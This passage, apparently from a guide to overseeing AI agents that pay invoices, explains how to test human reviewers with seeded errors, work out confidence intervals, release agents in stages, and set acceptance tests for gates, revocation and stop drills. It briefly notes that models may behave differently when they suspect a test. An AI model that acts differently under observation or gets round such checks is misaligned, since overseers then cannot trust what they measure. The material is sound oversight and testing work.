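The override rate is the share of requests that a reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose the officer rejects 20 of 1,000 requests over five weeks, all of them correctly. The override rate is 2%, and at least two explanations fit it:

| | Good agents, attentive officer | Poor agents, inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 22 | 100 |
| Rejected | 20 | 20 |
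| Wrong payments approved | 2 | 80 |
| Catch rate | About 90% | 20% |

The company can tell an attentive officer from an inattentive one by seeding errors among the ordinary requests. If it adds 60, the attentive officer should catch about 54 (90%) and the inattentive one about 12 (20%). Dividing the override rate by the measured catch rate then gives an estimate of how often the agents are wrong. With a 2% override rate, the estimate is about 2.2% if the officer is attentive and 10% if the officer is inattentive.

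The gateway has to block every seeded payment even if the officer approves it. The company should leave the seeded requests out of the override rate, since they provide no information about the agents.

Other industries already test people with planted cases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents the regulator knows but they don't.

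### How many seeded errors are enough

If the officer catches 54 of 60 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 90%, but another 60 might give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

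If the officer catches 54 of 60 errors, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%. As explained earlier, asking the officer about payments flagged by the automated reviewer is worthwhile only if the officer catches at least about 75% of the errors. The whole interval is above 75%, so the officer passes. Catching 18 of 20 is also 90%, but the interval would run from 70% to 97%, so the company couldn't be sure that the officer catches enough errors.

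A perfect score leaves some doubt too. An officer who misses 5% of errors still has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row, so a score of 60 out of 60 doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The officer would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss to show a miss rate of no more than 1%.

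The officer sees about 40 requests a day, so 300 seeded errors in a month would make up more than a quarter of the queue. Seeding two or three a day gives 60 in five weeks and costs $300 in review time.

### Why the result can be too favourable

The interval accounts for chance, but not for seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose half of the real errors are wrong amounts, which the officer catches 95% of the time, and half are forged account numbers, which the officer catches 40% of the time. The true catch rate is 67.5%. If 50 of the 60 seeded errors are wrong amounts, the officer will catch about 86% of the seeded errors and wrongly pass the test.

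Reporting the catch rate separately for each type of error exposes the problem, but it requires more seeded errors. For example, if reviewers catch 4 of 10 forged accounts, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 17% to 69%.

Real differences can be even larger. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%), but the share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

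The timing of seeded errors may matter too. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an obvious failure may make people alert only briefly. A company that seeds errors in clusters, or tells the officer about each one immediately, could therefore end up measuring that brief alertness. It should spread the errors out and give the results at the end.

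Recognisable errors cause a similar bias. If every seeded invoice comes from an unfamiliar supplier with a round total, the officer will soon learn the pattern. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. The best seeded errors are copies of real ones with the names and amounts changed. Reid and colleagues suggest also using past cases, once someone has had time to establish the right decision.

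A seeded error must also be a real error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can find flaws in research designs, reviewers first compare the original and altered designs and choose the sounder one, then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is fair and consequential. The company could ask the deputy to review the seeded invoices the same way and discard any that a careful person could reasonably approve.

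### Releasing the network in stages

Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide describes four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more harm if something fails. For the invoice company, they could be:

1. **Simulation.** The agents process made-up invoices with a simulated bank.
2. **Isolated test copy.** They process past invoices with the real software and permissions, but can't reach the bank.
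3. **Pilot.** They pay 50 real invoices a day, and a person approves every payment.
4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** They handle all 1,000, with the planned gates, samples and seeded errors.

A pilot can hide problems because people watch it more closely than they will watch the finished system. The company should therefore run the last weeks of the pilot with the level of review planned for the finished system and a low spending limit.

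For simulations, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. If 1% of simulated payments are wrong and the factor is three, the company should plan for 3%, or 30 wrong payments a day. Choosing the factor requires judgement.

### Granting and withdrawing autonomy

Zhu and Cai point out that one successful run shows a task is possible but gives little evidence about rare failures. The amount of evidence needed depends on the cost of a mistake. The earlier threshold for large payments to new suppliers was 0.997, or an error rate of about 0.3%. By the 3/*n* shortcut, the company would need about 980 such payments without an error before it could justify removing their approval gate on cost grounds. At 25 a day, that would take almost eight weeks. For small payments, which had a threshold of 0.875, it would need about 24.

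Someone has to check those payments carefully, because a lack of complaints doesn't show that they were correct. The gate for changed bank details should stay even if the record is clean, because a fraudster could start next week.

Withdrawing autonomy should take less evidence than granting it. If even one rejected payment goes out, the agents should return to the previous stage until someone finds the cause. If a smaller share of the seeded errors is caught, the company can restore the earlier gates while it seeds more errors.

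Some changes make old results unreliable even when nothing has gone wrong:

| Change | Why earlier results may not apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It makes different mistakes and may escalate less readily | All |
| New prompt or layout | Agents may pass on different information | Known errors, handoff faults |
| New tool or permission | Agents can take actions that nobody has rated | Gates, revocation, stop drill |
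| New business partner | Its agents may use other formats or not reply | Handoff faults, unanswered requests |
| New reviewer or screen | The catch rate belonged to the old one | Seeded errors, reconstruction |

A provider can also update a model without the company noticing. Running a small, fixed set of tests every week would help detect this.

### Trials and expert judgement

In some trials, people improved the results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent as it operated websites were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. Supervision also took more mental effort, and participants missed some of the agent's actions while switching between its plan and the live screen.

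But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. (Anthropic's comparison tested people in place of an automated reviewer.) The advice on reviewers' workloads, reconstruction exercises and staged release is sensible but rests mainly on expert judgement.

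*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the tasks the policies required of them.

### Acceptance table

The limits below are for the invoice company. The earlier estimate was that an automated reviewer must catch at least 47% of errors to be better than the company's own list of risky payments. The second row uses 57 out of 100 because the lower end of the 95% interval for that result is 47%.

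| Safeguard | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 60 realistic seeded errors over five weeks | The officer catches fewer than 52, so the interval extends below 75% |
| Automated reviewer | 100 known errors in incoming invoices | Fewer than 57 reach the officer |
| Approval gate | Reject one payment and change another after approval | Either payment leaves |
| Handoff format | Remove each required field in turn | Any payment goes ahead without the field |
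| Escalation route | Officer and deputy don't answer | The payment leaves, or a second request opens |
| Revocation | Withdraw permission during a batch | The gateway or bank accepts a later payment |
| Stop procedure | Unannounced drill with one unresponsive agent | Any agent can still act after ten minutes |
| Recovery | Restore an hour-old checkpoint in the test copy | The agents try to pay an invoice twice |
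| Records | Reconstruct an invoice with a planted fault | Reviewers can't find the faulty handoff within 30 minutes |
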